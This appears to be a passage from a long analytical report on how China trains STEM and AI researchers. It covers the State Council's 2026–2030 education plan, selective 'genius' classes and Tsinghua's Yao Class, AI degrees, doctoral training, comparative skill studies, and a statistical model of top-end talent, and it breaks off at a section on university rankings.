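The State Council, China's cabinet, published its education plan for 2026 to 2030 on 29 June 2026. *Education powerhouse* (Huang, 2026) reports that the education ministry called international competition for talent and technology "unprecedentedly fierce" and said that population change posed new challenges. According to commentary in a bulletin from the Development Planning Division and Discipline Development Office (发展规划处、学科建设办公室), the number of people of junior secondary age will peak in 2026, of senior secondary age in 2029 and of university age in 2032. Universities therefore need more places for now, even though births have fallen.

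The main numerical targets are these:

| Area | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Double First-Class universities | Over 100,000 more undergraduate places | 发展规划处、学科建设办公室 |
| Applied universities | About 200 strong institutions | 发展规划处、学科建设办公室 |
| Basic disciplines | About 300 training bases for top students | Huang |
| Engineering | Over 100 engineering and technology centres | Huang |
| Vocational training | 200 bases in key sectors and about 100 regional consortiums with industry | Huang |

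Divided evenly among the 147 Double First-Class universities, 100,000 places would come to about 680 each. Some universities added more than half that number in 2026. Southeast University added 600 places, Xidian University 400 and Xi'an Jiaotong University 360, with AI and robotics among the main areas of growth, according to gmt8press' *Newly added professional majors such as AI and robots* (2026).

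Under the State Council's plan, most new high-quality bachelor's and postgraduate places will be in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine, and the government will found several new research universities. The places in agriculture and medicine will not raise the STEM share on the narrow definition, and they will add little to AI research.

The State Council wants doctoral training centres with global influence and a larger proportion of postgraduates among all students. Organisations that carry out major research projects will get preference when the state allocates student numbers, and more research institutes will be able to award doctorates. The wider national plan for the same period would raise engineering's share of master's and doctoral training, according to a passage reprinted by Hangzhou Normal University (杭州师范大学, 2026). The plan also sets a 65% target for the gross enrolment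 rate, up from 61.3% in 2025.

Much of the growth will have little to do with research. The State Council wants more vocational institutions that award bachelor's degrees, and more students in them. The ministry has added 27 vocational subjects, open to students from 2027, according to China Daily's *27 new majors aim to bolster skilled talent* (2026). In the bulletin's commentary, Li Liguo, a professor at Tsinghua, explained the interest in applied universities. He argued that China's 1,412 bachelor's-level institutions all try to become research universities because they lack good models of another kind, and that their graduates do not match what employers need.

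### How well central allocation works

The best argument for central allocation is speed. In 2026 the share of courses that Chinese universities opened or closed passed 10% in a single year for the first time. The total for the previous five years was just over 30%. American universities also expanded their computing degrees quickly, but they were following student demand. The Chinese system gives a government a much stronger tool when it wants more semiconductor engineers than there are students eager to enter the field.

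Adding courses quickly is less useful if universities all add the same ones. By 20 August 2026, 111 universities had proposed more than 630 new courses for the following year, according to Yicai Global's *Low-Altitude Tech and Engineering Tops Chinese Universities’ 2026 New Majors List* (2026). The most popular proposal was low-altitude technology and engineering, which covers drones and other low-flying aircraft. The state has promoted the industry heavily, and universities have good reason to follow such signals whether or not each can teach the subject well.

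Data science courses spread similarly, with three universities approved to offer a degree in data science and big data technology in 2016 and more than 600 by 2020, according to the ministry's annual lists. It is too early to call this a mistake, but the history of older computing courses is a reason for caution. Universities opened many courses in information management and in information and computing science during the expansion that began in 1999, and both subjects later ranked near the top of Chinese press counts of closures. The national total of 12,200 closures does not separate recent courses from old ones, so it cannot be used to tell how many closures corrected a rush to open courses.

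Officials know the match is poor. The ministry's own newspaper, in an editorial reprinted by 发展规划处、学科建设办公室, listed training out of step with industry, too few high-level specialists and shortages of skilled workers. *高教资讯* (2026), a digest from the University of Jinan, attributes the mismatch to long-standing information barriers and delays between government, universities and the market.

The State Council's main remedy is to tie enrolment plans more closely to graduates' jobs, with "red and yellow cards" as warnings. Universities already have a reason to care about graduates' employment. *高教动态* (2025), a Hangzhou Normal University bulletin, reported that the ministry planned to make it an important factor in judging Double First-Class universities.

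Jobs data should help officials close courses that have failed for years, but they are a poor guide to which courses to open. If officials respond in 2027 to the jobs that graduates found in 2026, the students they admit will not graduate until 2031. In 1976 the American labour economist Richard Freeman described a similar delay in the market for engineers. High starting salaries attracted students, who graduated together four years later and pushed salaries down. American students face this problem even though they choose their subjects freely, but they can at least switch when job prospects change, whereas Lin would need her university's permission to leave materials engineering.

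## Selective classes, AI degrees and doctoral training

Lin entered her engineering course through the gaokao, as most Chinese STEM students do. Many of China's best-known AI researchers left that route at about fifteen, when a leading high school picked them for a special science class.

### Olympiads and "genius" classes

Schools call these "experimental" or "competition" classes, but they are popularly known as "genius" classes. An estimated 100,000 teenagers enter them each year, according to *China’s genius plan to win the AI race is already paying off* (Wu, 2026), by a Financial Times correspondent who attended one in Hangzhou. That is less than 1% of the 13.35 million people who took the gaokao in 2025.

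The pupils train for national competitions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology or computing, which lead to the International Science Olympiads. Computing is now the most popular of these subjects. Wu's class had two years to finish the three-year school syllabus and about half of university-level chemistry and mathematics, and dropped history, geography and politics to make time. China first entered the mathematics olympiad in 1985, when its two contestants won one bronze medal. In 2025 it sent 23 contestants to the olympiads and 22 won gold.

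Some schools have a broader aim. Huanqiu describes a Beijing class, named after the physicist Ye Qisun, that teaches calculus and other early university courses but also takes pupils to universities and factories at least twice a term.

Wu gives no source for the 100,000 figure. If every class had 50 pupils, as Wu's did, 100,000 pupils would fill about 2,000 classes, which is plausible because thousands of schools run one. Schools run the classes themselves, and a class at a famous Beijing school is probably far harder to enter than one in a small city. Semafor repeated the figure as the annual intake of "Beijing's so-called genius program", which wrongly suggests a single state scheme with one entrance standard.

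### Direct admission and the Strong Foundation Plan

The main reward for a competition pupil is a university place without having to take the gaokao. By Wu's account, about 3% of genius-class pupils win one, or roughly 3,000 a year. The others return to the ordinary syllabus with a year left before the exam. Eight of the 50 pupils in Wu's own class qualified, under older and looser rules.

Even 3,000 may be too high an estimate for direct admission in the strict sense, which means entering university without taking the gaokao. Since 2014 the education ministry has reserved this exemption for olympiad pupils who reach the national training squads, a few hundred a year. Wu's 3% probably includes pupils who still take the gaokao but need a lower score. At the end of 2025 the authorities tightened the rules again, so that only the top tenth of national prize winners can go directly to Tsinghua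 or Peking University.

The ministry opened a second route, the Strong Foundation Plan, in 2020 for pupils with strong gaokao results and an interest in basic subjects. The gaokao counts for at least 85% of an applicant's final mark, and the university's own tests make up the rest. The subjects include mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, history and philosophy, as well as newer areas such as AI and quantum information, according to AcademicJobs (2026), a recruitment site.

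Students in the plan have a protected path to postgraduate study. Tianjin University's *天津大学接收本校 2022 级强基计划学生转段攻读 2026 级研究生章程*, its rules for students who started in 2022, encourages them to go straight from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate in the same subject. Those who change subject can normally apply only for a doctorate, either in the national programmes for engineers and integrated circuits or in academic fields that are short of people. Fudan University's *关于强基计划学生转段申请 2027级研究生填报院系、专业、培养层次的说明* (2026) is more flexible and lets students change field for either a master's degree or a doctorate if their department agrees. Fudan's options include philosophy and Marxist theory, so counting the plan's total intake would overstate its contribution to AI.

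The plan is also too recent to explain much of China's current lead. Its first students finished their bachelor's degrees in 2024 and were at most starting the second year of a doctorate when NeurIPS met in late 2025.

Tsinghua's programme for mathematicians, led by Yau Shing-tung, starts even earlier. It takes some pupils before their final year of high school and trains them through to a doctorate. It accepts no more than 100 students a year, according to Caixin's *Tsinghua Program Shows the Challenges of Nurturing World-Class Mathematicians* (2025).

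### Tsinghua's Yao Class

The Yao Class at Tsinghua University is the most famous of the special undergraduate classes. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award for computer science in 2000, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 and founded the class a year later, at first as a joint venture with Microsoft. Tsinghua dates the first enrolment to 2006, but the first students graduated in 2008 because the earliest members were already at the university. Lou Tiancheng, for example, had spent more than a year in the computing department before he joined the class.

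Olympiad medals are only one way in. In 2016 the class took 39 students, according to Tsinghua University's *交叉信息院年报2016* (2017), the annual report of the institute that runs it:

| Route | Students |
|---|---|
| Recruited at competitions | 6 |
| Top gaokao scorers | 5 |
| Transfers from other departments | 4 |
| Written test and interview after arriving at Tsinghua | 24 |

Most of that year's class therefore came from students Tsinghua had already admitted. Medals seem to have mattered more in 2019. Wu cites a school report that 24 of the 27 new students held gold medals and the other three had come first in their provinces in the gaokao.

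Yao gave Xinmin Weekly (2025) a different account of the selection, saying that more than 100 students apply each year and that he chooses 12 or 13 based on a spark of innovation rather than their scores. He may have been describing only one of the routes, since the official intake is much larger. In 2021, the Yao Class admitted 38 students, an AI class 29 and a quantum information class 19, according to Tsinghua University's *交叉信息院2021年报*. Yao also founded the other two classes, and the university merged all three in 2022.

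Tsinghua's published curriculum for the Yao Class requires 151 credits: 47 in general education, 69 in computing and related subjects, and 35 in practical work and research. The compulsory foundation includes two calculus courses, linear algebra and abstract algebra. Students spend two years on fundamentals and then specialise in computer science, AI or quantum information. According to Tsinghua University's *About Yao Class*, lecturers teach the specialist courses in English, every student goes abroad on an exchange, and the whole final year is for research.

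In spring 2020, nearly 20 school pupils with direct admission sat in on one of Yao's university courses online before they enrolled, according to Tsinghua University's *交叉信息研究院年报2020*. Members of the class had published 485 papers as undergraduates by December 2023. Two of them were first authors of papers that NeurIPS singled out in 2021, a distinction given to about 3% of submissions. Counts of AI researchers therefore include a few students who do not yet have a degree.

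Most graduates have gone on to further study, often outside mainland China. Of the 34 who finished in 2016, 26 went to universities outside the mainland, four entered Chinese graduate schools and four took jobs. Tsinghua's guide for 2024 applicants reports 587 graduates in 16 years, of whom at least 36 held academic posts, nearly 20 of them in mainland China or Hong Kong.

The guide profiles ten of these academics. Nine earned their doctorates in the United States, and six were still teaching there, including Chen Danqi at Princeton and Ma Tengyu and Wu Jiajun at Stanford. Li Shi had returned from the University at Buffalo to Nanjing University, and Wu Yi from Berkeley to Tsinghua. A US visa decision or a job offer from a Chinese university could therefore have changed which country benefited from the same undergraduate training.

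Other graduates started companies. Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu founded Megvii, which became known for face recognition, and Lou co-founded Pony.ai, which makes robotaxis. Graduates advise on each other's projects and pool capital, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*.

The class is too small to account for a lead in the number of researchers. If all 587 graduates had become AI researchers and worked in China, they would make up about 2% of the 30,000 whom Digital Science counted there. The class matters more as a source of leaders and as a model for other universities.

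Tsinghua University (2010) reported that the ministry was already promoting similar classes at ten top universities. They have since spread to lower-ranked universities. The University of Science and Technology Beijing runs a class in mathematics and AI with a research institute. It selects students who are already enrolled at the university, and each has one supervisor from the university and one from the institute. Zhejiang University of Technology, a provincial university, has a selective computing class for students who want to do basic research.

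### The undergraduate degree in artificial intelligence

The ministry first approved a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence in March 2019, at 35 universities. Its annual lists brought the total to more than 500 by 2024, and later additions have probably taken it past 600. Wu writes that in 2018 schools and universities founded 35 classes with "AI" in their names. The number is the same, so this may be a garbled account of the ministry's first approvals, which universities had applied for in 2018.

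The first students to take the AI degree graduated in 2023, so few of them can have been among the 2025 NeurIPS authors. Most Chinese authors in that sample must have studied another subject, such as computing, electronics, automation or mathematics.

Counting AI degrees also misses some of the best AI teaching. Students in the AI class that Tsinghua opened in 2019 receive a degree in computer science and technology, according to Tsinghua University's *计算机科学实验班（姚班）人工智能学堂班（智班）报考指南2019* (2019). And if a university renames an ordinary computing course as an AI degree, the count rises even though the teaching hasn't changed.

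Students in Tsinghua's AI track take introductory AI, mathematics for AI, machine learning, deep learning, computer vision, natural language processing, data mining and databases. They also complete a project that combines AI with another field. The track requires 153 credits, of which 46 are for university-wide courses. Those courses include 17 credits of political theory, about a ninth of the degree.

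Guangdong University of Finance and Economics teaches many of the same subjects in its AI-focused computing degree, including mathematics, hardware, software and the main algorithms. But the degree mainly prepares students to develop, deploy and manage AI systems in fields such as manufacturing and finance, while Tsinghua aims to train leading researchers. A student at the Guangdong university has less reason to spend a year on an original problem and probably fewer people to supervise that work.

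The most common worry is whether there are enough teachers. In *Can China's universities power it to victory in the global AI race?* (Packer and Huang, 2025), Futao Huang, a professor of higher education at Hiroshima University, writes that many top universities have greatly increased AI enrolment without matching increases in teachers, research funding or laboratories. Ruibin Bai, who leads an AI research group at the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, was more positive, saying that nearly all Chinese universities had received heavy investment in AI and were hiring many more staff. Both accounts can be right if student numbers have grown faster than staff numbers.

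The shortage is probably worse at weaker universities. Companies pay AI specialists more than universities do, as Bai acknowledges, and a provincial university cannot offset the lower pay with a reputation or students like Tsinghua's. Leading universities also keep their courses up to date through joint laboratories with companies, which have less reason to build one at a university with few strong researchers. More than 500 universities offer the degree, so the typical AI student attends a weaker one.

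### Master's and doctoral training

Students enter Chinese graduate schools in two main ways. Strong universities may nominate their best final-year students, who then skip the national postgraduate entrance examination. Everyone else must take it, competing with more than three million others. The exam gives graduates of provincial universities a chance to join a good laboratory, but departments have often filled many of their places with nominated students by then.

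Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which runs the Yao Class, looks for prospective graduate students at summer camps a year before they finish their undergraduate degrees. It invited about 80 third-year undergraduates in 2016 and more than 180 in 2021. The home universities it names are all famous, such as Peking, Zhejiang, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. From 2016 to 2021, the institute's doctoral intake rose from 14 to 51 and its master's intake from 6 to 11.

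National figures for AI are harder to find because the ministry's public tables group postgraduates under broad headings such as engineering. The government wants more postgraduates in priority subjects. A Shanghai Normal University digest reported in January 2026 that revised rules for authorising universities to award postgraduate degrees include a special review for exceptional expansion.

Companies take part in much of the training. According to Packer and Huang, Alibaba's and Tencent's research laboratories fund university projects and have helped design AI courses and internships. Huawei works with several Double First-Class universities on AI chips. Companies attract students who want to study large models mainly with their computing power, because building a leading model now costs more than universities can afford on their own.

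Since 2022 the government has also set up special colleges for engineers at universities and large companies. Their postgraduates usually have one supervisor from a university and one from a company, and spend a long period working on a company's problem. A law on academic degrees that took effect in January 2025 lets candidates for professional doctorates defend a practical result, such as a machine or a design, instead of a thesis. Wei Lianfeng of the Harbin Institute of Technology was one of the first to do so, presenting a laser welding system in September 2025.

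An engineer who earns one of these doctorates adds to China's total of STEM doctorates but need not have published anything. Academic students may also face less pressure to publish. 杨 (2025) reports in China Youth Daily that Tsinghua has been changing its assessment of postgraduates since 2019 so that it no longer depends on papers alone. If other universities follow, China's number of conference authors could grow more slowly than its number of capable researchers.

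AI companies recruit some students before they start a doctorate. Wang Zihan joined DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, as an intern in 2024, aged 21. He worked on one of R1's predecessors, then left for a doctorate at Northwestern University in Illinois. Dai Wenyuan, who founded the AI company Fourth Paradigm, told Wu that fresh graduates now do some of the company's most advanced work. Doctoral totals leave out people who stay in such jobs, though those people may still appear as authors of papers.

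### A broad base or a narrow track

The Economist's argument that scale matters is common. Brookings points out that even a small percentage of top talent is a large number of people in a system of China's size, and an article published by King's College London calls the country's STEM graduates its most important asset.

The number of potential leading researchers gained from a higher STEM share depends on how able the additional students are. Pupils who are very good at mathematics are much more likely than others to choose STEM, so many of the ablest would study it even if the share were low. Suppose 10,000 people in each year group could become leading researchers, and 8,000 of them would choose STEM when its share of students was 20%, and 9,000 when it was 40%. Doubling the share would then increase the number of them in STEM by only an eighth. If everyone chose a subject at random,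 the number would double from 2,000 to 4,000.

The gain could be even smaller, judging by Wu's class, where Wu was the only one of 50 pupils to choose a degree outside the sciences. If other genius classes are similar, nearly all their pupils already choose science degrees, so raising the STEM share would add few of them. One class from many years ago is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect when schools direct able children towards science at fifteen.

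A larger base of candidates also raises the level of the very best by less than people tend to assume. If ability follows a normal distribution, doubling the number of candidates from one million to two million raises the likely level of the best one by only about 0.14 standard deviations. The number of people above any fixed standard does double, which would matter for a count of researchers, provided the new candidates were as able on average as the old ones.

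The case for the narrow track rests on how early and how strictly China selects students. Critics of the system agree that selection is early and strict. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who went to some of Hangzhou's top schools, calls the system highly inefficient. Qian argues in *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"* that the few who succeed depend on a mass of talented students who fail. On this account, China needs a broad base of schoolchildren who study advanced mathematics, and this base has little to do with how many students later enrol in STEM degrees.

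The sizes of the different groups help to show which explanations are possible:

| Group | People a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| STEM bachelor's graduates, 2020 | 1.7 million | 凤凰网 |
| Entrants to genius classes | about 100,000 | Wu |
| STEM doctorates, 2022 | 50,970 | ITIF |
| Genius-class pupils admitted directly | about 3,000 | calculated from Wu |
| Entrants to Yao's three classes, 2021 | 86 | Tsinghua University |

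Direct admission alone is too small to account for China's 30,000 active AI researchers. At 3,000 pupils a year, it would take ten years to match that number, and every pupil would have to go into AI and work in China. Many do not. Some of Wu's classmates work in finance or healthcare, and some work in the United States. The genius classes as a whole could easily supply the researchers, since they take about a million pupils over ten years and only 3% would have to enter AI.

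Accounts of individual companies suggest that the narrow track of selective classes is important. Almost all of Wang's colleagues at DeepSeek had been in genius classes, and most had studied at Tsinghua, Peking or Zhejiang University. But DeepSeek is a small company that can choose among the best graduates, so its staff are a poor guide to the average researcher.

Wider evidence suggests that China's AI researchers come from more than a few selective programmes. In 2024, 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers, far more than the 39 universities in the old Project 985. But this count shows where researchers work, not where they studied, and a professor at a provincial university may well have studied at Tsinghua. Selecting students at fifteen also misses people. According to a study in the University of Jinan's digest, talent does not appear at a fixed age, and China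 should train more students first and select later. In 2016, the Yao Class selected 24 of its 39 students after they had arrived at university, although all of them had already met Tsinghua's entry standard.

The best test is to compare the share of AI authors who studied at each group of universities with that group's share of STEM graduates. Suppose the 39 universities awarded 6% of China's STEM bachelor's degrees but had taught 60% of its AI authors. Their graduates would then be more than 20 times as likely as other STEM graduates to become AI authors, and new STEM places at other universities would add few researchers. If the 39 had taught only 10% of the AI authors, STEM education at the other universities would matter much more.

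Even then, the number of undergraduates would not directly set the number of researchers. China awards about three STEM doctorates for every hundred STEM bachelor's degrees, and the state controls the number of doctoral places. Students make up 47% of China's AI researchers, so the count depends heavily on how many postgraduates universities are allowed to admit. Additional STEM undergraduates mostly increase competition for those places, which may raise the quality of the students admitted. If China had half as many STEM undergraduates but the same number of postgraduate places, it would probably have almost as many AI researchers as now, though some would be less able.

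## Testing what STEM students learn

Lin's degree in materials engineering and a degree from Tsinghua's Yao Class will each add one to China's count of STEM graduates, but the two graduates may differ enormously in what they can do. To find out whether Chinese graduates are as capable as American ones, researchers have to give students in both countries the same test.

It is hard to compare students fairly across countries. The students tested have to be a representative sample of their country, because results from famous universities alone will mostly reflect how those universities select students. The students also have to try about equally hard, and the questions have to be equally difficult in each language. Researchers usually have two people translate each question separately and settle the differences. They then look for questions that students in one country miss unusually often,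 given their scores on the rest of the test.

International tests are common in schools but rare in universities. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds. It also piloted a university test, AHELO, but dropped the main study, as Van Damme and Zahner recount in *Does Higher Education Teach Students to Think Critically?* (2022). The best evidence on STEM students therefore comes from two research projects led by Prashant Loyalka, an education researcher at Stanford University.

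### Computer science students in their final year

Loyalka told Stanford News (2019) that he wanted to test the common belief that American higher education is much stronger than other countries'. His team compared final-year computer science students on a two-hour exam from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit. The students took it in the language of their courses, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. College Seniors Beat Peers from China, India, Russia on CS Exam* (2019). Perry's *U.S. Students Have Achieved World Domination in Computer Science Skills* reports nationally representative samples of 678 students in China, 364 in India, 551 in Russia and 6,847 in the United States.

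Loyalka and colleagues (2019), in *Computer Science Skills Across China, India, Russia, and the United States*, found that American students scored 0.76 to 0.88 standard deviations higher than their peers in the other three, depending on the country. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The average American scored higher than about 80% of the students tested elsewhere, according to the World Bank's *Who Trains the Best Computer Scientists?* (2019). High-scoring international students did not account for the American lead.

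American students as a whole scored about as well as students at elite universities in the other three countries. Students at elite American universities scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than those elite students, which is about as wide as the overall gap between American students and students in the other countries.

The team tested students only at the end of their degrees, so the scores alone don't show how much students learned at university and how much they already knew when they arrived. The Chinese sample of 678 students is large enough to estimate a national average but far too small to describe the very best, since its top 1% is about seven students.

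### Skill levels and gains over a degree

The second project, reported in *Skill levels and gains in university STEM education* (Loyalka, Liu and colleagues, 2021), tested more than 30,000 computer science and electrical engineering students in China, India and Russia at several points in their degrees. It measured mathematics and physics skills over the first two years and critical thinking over all four. For the United States, the project had only critical thinking scores, which ETS supplied.

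The critical thinking test covers skills such as weighing evidence and building valid arguments. A separate study, *Assessing College Critical Thinking*, checked the Chinese version at 35 institutions and found it good enough for comparing groups when the results have little consequence for the student. A few questions did not distinguish well between strong and weak students, and students did better on paper than online. If a comparison mixed the two formats unevenly, a difference in format could therefore look like a difference in skill.

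*STEM Student Learning across Countries* (2021), a summary by Loyalka, Liu and Chirikov, reports that Chinese students began university with critical thinking skills about level with those of American first-years and much better than those of Indian and Russian ones. They also had the highest mathematics and physics scores of the three countries where students took those tests. The final study does not support the claim that they were two to three years ahead of Americans in critical thinking. That claim comes from 2016 press reports of the first results and is still repeated.

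After that, the Chinese students stopped improving. The blogger zhangrelay reprinted the detailed results in *大学STEM教育的技能水平和收获* ("Skill levels and gains in university STEM education", 2023). The changes over the first two years, in standard deviations, were:

| Universities | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| China, elite | no gain | no gain |
| China, other | −0.33 | no gain |
| India, elite | +0.31 | −0.40 |
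| India, other | +0.39 | +0.27 |
| Russia, elite | +0.26 | no gain |
| Russia, other | no gain | +0.24 |

Critical thinking did not improve at elite Chinese universities in the first two years either. At other Chinese universities, it fell by about half a standard deviation between the start of the third year and the end of the fourth (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.68). American students started level with Chinese students, but made significant gains over their degrees and finished far ahead.

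In every year of study, elite Chinese students still scored 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations higher in critical thinking than their counterparts in India and Russia. China's elite universities admit much stronger students than its other universities, but they did not teach them more. On this evidence, adding places at a Double First-Class university would affect which students get a prestigious degree more than how much they learn.

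SCCEI's *University Education in China*, a Stanford research centre's brief on the study, says that the STEM skills of Chinese undergraduates decline over four years, but the team tracked skills in mathematics and physics for only two. The study also has no American scores in those subjects, so it cannot show that American students learn more mathematics or physics than Chinese students do.

The American gain in critical thinking may partly reflect dropout. Many weaker American students leave before their fourth year, so fourth-years can score higher than first-years even if nobody has learned anything. Ou Lydia Liu, one of Loyalka's co-authors, raised this problem the same year in a separate paper with Roohr and colleagues, *Are Fourth-Year College Students Better Critical Thinkers than Their First-Year Peers?* (2021), whose answer was "Not So Much". However, the meta-analysis *Does College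 Teach Critical Thinking?* found substantial improvement over a normal time at college. American students probably do gain some critical thinking skill, but the size of the gain is less certain than the Chinese results because few Chinese students drop out.

### What school results add

School tests support the finding that many Chinese students arrive at university strong in mathematics. In PISA 2025, pupils in Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang averaged 612 points in mathematics, ahead of second-placed Singapore, at 563, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. American pupils averaged 463, Tennessee Firefly reported, the same as the OECD average.

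The OECD estimates that a year of schooling corresponds to about 20 points, which would put the Chinese pupils more than seven years ahead of 15-year-old Americans. That is hard to believe, and the OECD warns against applying the conversion mechanically to gaps between countries.

The four places are also among China's richest and have only about a seventh of its population. EducationHQ notes that they do not represent the country as a whole. The choice of provinces has made a large difference to China's ranking before. China came first in 2009 and 2012, when only Shanghai took part, but fell to sixth in mathematics in 2015 after Beijing, Guangdong and Jiangsu joined, as Li reported in the South China Morning Post. Zhejiang has since replaced Guangdong.

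American schools have a fairly strong top group that the country's average score doesn't show. The OECD reports that 13% of American pupils reached the two highest levels in science, against an average of 7% across its member countries. The four Chinese places would still be far ahead. About a third of their pupils would pass 633, the mark for those two levels, if their scores followed a normal distribution with their average of 597 and standard deviation of a little under 90.

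Older American pupils are not doing well either. The average mathematics score of twelfth-graders, who are in their final year of school, was 3 points lower in 2024 than in 2019 on a 300-point scale, according to *Average mathematics score decreases for twelfth-graders compared to 2019* from NAEP, the American government's testing programme. About 19,300 pupils took the test and 45% scored below its "Basic" level, Chalkbeat's *NAEP scores for class of 2024 show major declines* (2025) reported. Only 22% reached "Proficient", a standard above grade level, according to the Washington Policy Center.

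The scores fell among lower-performing American pupils, few of whom would have gone on to a doctorate in machine learning. The decline is therefore more likely to reduce the number of Americans who can start a STEM degree than the number who become AI researchers.

### Why strong entrants can gain little

One explanation is that strong students have less room to improve. Zhangrelay suggests that Chinese schools develop pupils' potential so early that universities can add little. Finland offers a partial parallel, since its students entered university with higher average scores than Americans on a critical thinking test and gained less, according to CAE, which develops such tests. But Chinese and American students in Loyalka's study had similar critical thinking scores at entry, and only the Americans improved. A lack of room also does not explain why scores fell at China's less selective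 universities, where students had more room to improve than those at elite ones.

Incentives are a better explanation. Loyalka told Times Higher Education that most Chinese students were "virtually guaranteed" to pass their courses and graduate on time (*Many science courses ‘fail to improve critical thinking’*, 2021). Employers therefore judge graduates by which university admitted them, and students learn that getting in matters more than how they do once there. Lin's future employer will see a provincial engineering university on her application, and top marks in materials science may not improve her chances much.

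Tiredness may add to this. In Stanford Graduate School of Education's *Study finds Chinese students excel in critical thinking. Until college*, Loyalka described students as exhausted by the time they arrive at college.

Lecturers have also had little reason to put teaching first. Qiang Zha, an education professor at York University in Canada, wrote in the *Journal of International Higher Education* in September 2025 that two decades of Chinese funding had favoured research and clearly weakened teaching. This funding may therefore have increased the number of papers from Chinese universities while doing little for most of their undergraduates.

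### Effort on tests that do not count

Students have no personal reason to do well on most of these tests, so a low score may reflect boredom. Gneezy, List and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Success in Education* (2017) by giving 447 American pupils and 280 pupils in Shanghai 25 old PISA mathematics questions to answer in 25 minutes. Just before the test, a randomly chosen half received $25, or a similar sum in yuan, and learned that they would lose a dollar for each question they got wrong.

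The money raised American scores by 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations and left Shanghai scores unchanged. Students had no time to study, so the American gain must have come from effort. Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same effort would add 22 to 24 points to America's PISA score, enough to move the country from 36th to 19th in 2012. The 2019 version of their paper included a fourth Shanghai school and reached the same conclusion.

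Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA for the OECD, told The Hechinger Report he did not accept that not paying pupils distorts international comparisons. Even if Gneezy and colleagues are right, 24 points is only about a sixth of the 149-point gap in 2025. American pupils were also less likely than others to rush their answers that year, according to Chalkbeat (2026).

The objection about effort is more serious for the university results. A final-year student who already has a job or a postgraduate place may put little effort into a test for researchers, even if Shanghai school pupils try hard. People do not usually become much worse at reasoning between the ages of 20 and 22, so part of the half-point fall in critical thinking probably reflects falling effort. That change in effort would have to be large, with more than double the effect that cash had among American pupils. The fall in mathematics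 is easier to accept as real, because students forget methods they no longer use.

### How old the results are

The people Loyalka tested left university years ago. The final-year students in the computer science study, published in March 2019, have all graduated, and the first-years whose scores contributed to the 2016 results would have graduated by about 2020.

The results are old enough to help explain China's current lead, because AI authors now in their late twenties started university at about the same time as those first-years. But they are badly out of date for judging what Lin will learn. In 2018 the education ministry told universities to abolish the easy last-chance resits that had let failing students graduate. If universities enforce the rule, students have more reason to work, but no international test has yet measured the effect.

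The newest evidence on Chinese students is a meta-analysis, *Critical thinking skills of Chinese students* (Qu, Chang and Fan, 2026). It pooled 79 studies with 8,860 participants who had taken a 34-question American test or its Chinese version. The average score was 43%, or between 14 and 15 questions right, which is moderate according to the test's manual. Engineering and science students scored lower than those in medicine, the liberal arts and education. Scores did not differ significantly by year of study, which fits Loyalka's finding of little or no gain.

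However, it cannot show whether teaching has improved, because Qu and colleagues combine studies from 2002 to 2025 into one average. They also found no significant difference between types of university, which is surprising. In a national assessment of 16,000 undergraduates that they cite, students at Project 985 universities averaged 64 points and those at ordinary four-year universities averaged 52. The pooled studies had only about 112 participants each, so they may have been too small and too varied to reveal the difference.

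### Averages and the top end

AI researchers come from the top of the range, and a country with a lower average can still have more people there if it is large enough. Suppose skill follows a normal distribution. The number of graduates above a threshold *T* is then:

number above *T* = *N* × [1 − Φ((*T* − μ) ÷ σ)]

Here *N* is the number of graduates, μ their average skill, σ the standard deviation of their skill, and Φ the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given point. The table uses the 2020 totals for STEM bachelor's degrees, 1.7 million in China and 500,000 in the United States, and the same σ for both countries. It shows results for two gaps in average skill, a small one of 0.2 standard deviations and one of 0.8, which is close to the gap in the computer science study.

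| Threshold, in standard deviations above the American average | United States | China, average 0.2 lower | China, average 0.8 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250,000 | 715,000 | 360,000 |
| 1 | 79,000 | 196,000 | 61,000 |
| 2 | 11,400 | 23,600 | 4,300 |
| 3 | 675 | 1,170 | 120 |

With the small gap, China has more people than the United States above every threshold up to nearly six standard deviations, a level nobody in either country reaches. With the larger gap, China has more only for thresholds up to about 0.6 standard deviations, and the United States has more above any higher threshold.

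The result also depends on how widely ability varies within each country. If China's average were 0.8 lower but its standard deviation were 1.3 instead of 1, it would have almost 3,000 people above the highest threshold, more than four times the American number. China's selective classes and steep ranking of universities could produce a wider spread. In one study that Qu and colleagues cite, 1,042 students at top Chinese universities scored higher than their American counterparts in critical thinking. In the computer science study, which tested a different skill, students at elite American universities scored higher than those at elite Chinese ones.

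Which gap to use depends on when students develop the skills that matter for research. If those skills depend mostly on ability at entry, the critical thinking results suggest no gap, and China would have 3.4 times as many people above any threshold. If they depend on what students know at graduation, the gap of 0.8 is more relevant, though it probably overstates the difference among future researchers, who go on to years of doctoral training. With that gap and equal spreads, China would have fewer than half as many people as the United States above a threshold of two standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with its current lead in AI authors.

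The same calculation applies to a rise in the STEM share. Suppose a country doubles its number of STEM graduates, and the added graduates average 0.8 standard deviations lower than the original ones. The number of graduates more than two standard deviations above the original average then rises by only about 11%.

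## Reading the rise of Chinese universities in the rankings

Chinese universities climbed the world rankings in the same years that their students gained little on Loyalka's tests. Both results can be right, because rankings mostly measure research and reputation and measure little of what undergraduates learn. A higher rank might still help explain China's lead in AI researchers, since most researchers train in university laboratories. Whether it does depends on what the ranking counts, how it weights each part, and whether a university scores higher merely for being large.

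### Many papers or good papers

CWTS, a research centre at Leiden University in the Netherlands, compiles the Leiden Ranking using only publication data and lets users choose what to rank by. Pagell (2026), a librarian who writes about rankings, reports these results from the 2025 edition, which covers papers published from 2020 to 2023. A paper is "highly cited" here if it is among the 10% most cited in its field and year.

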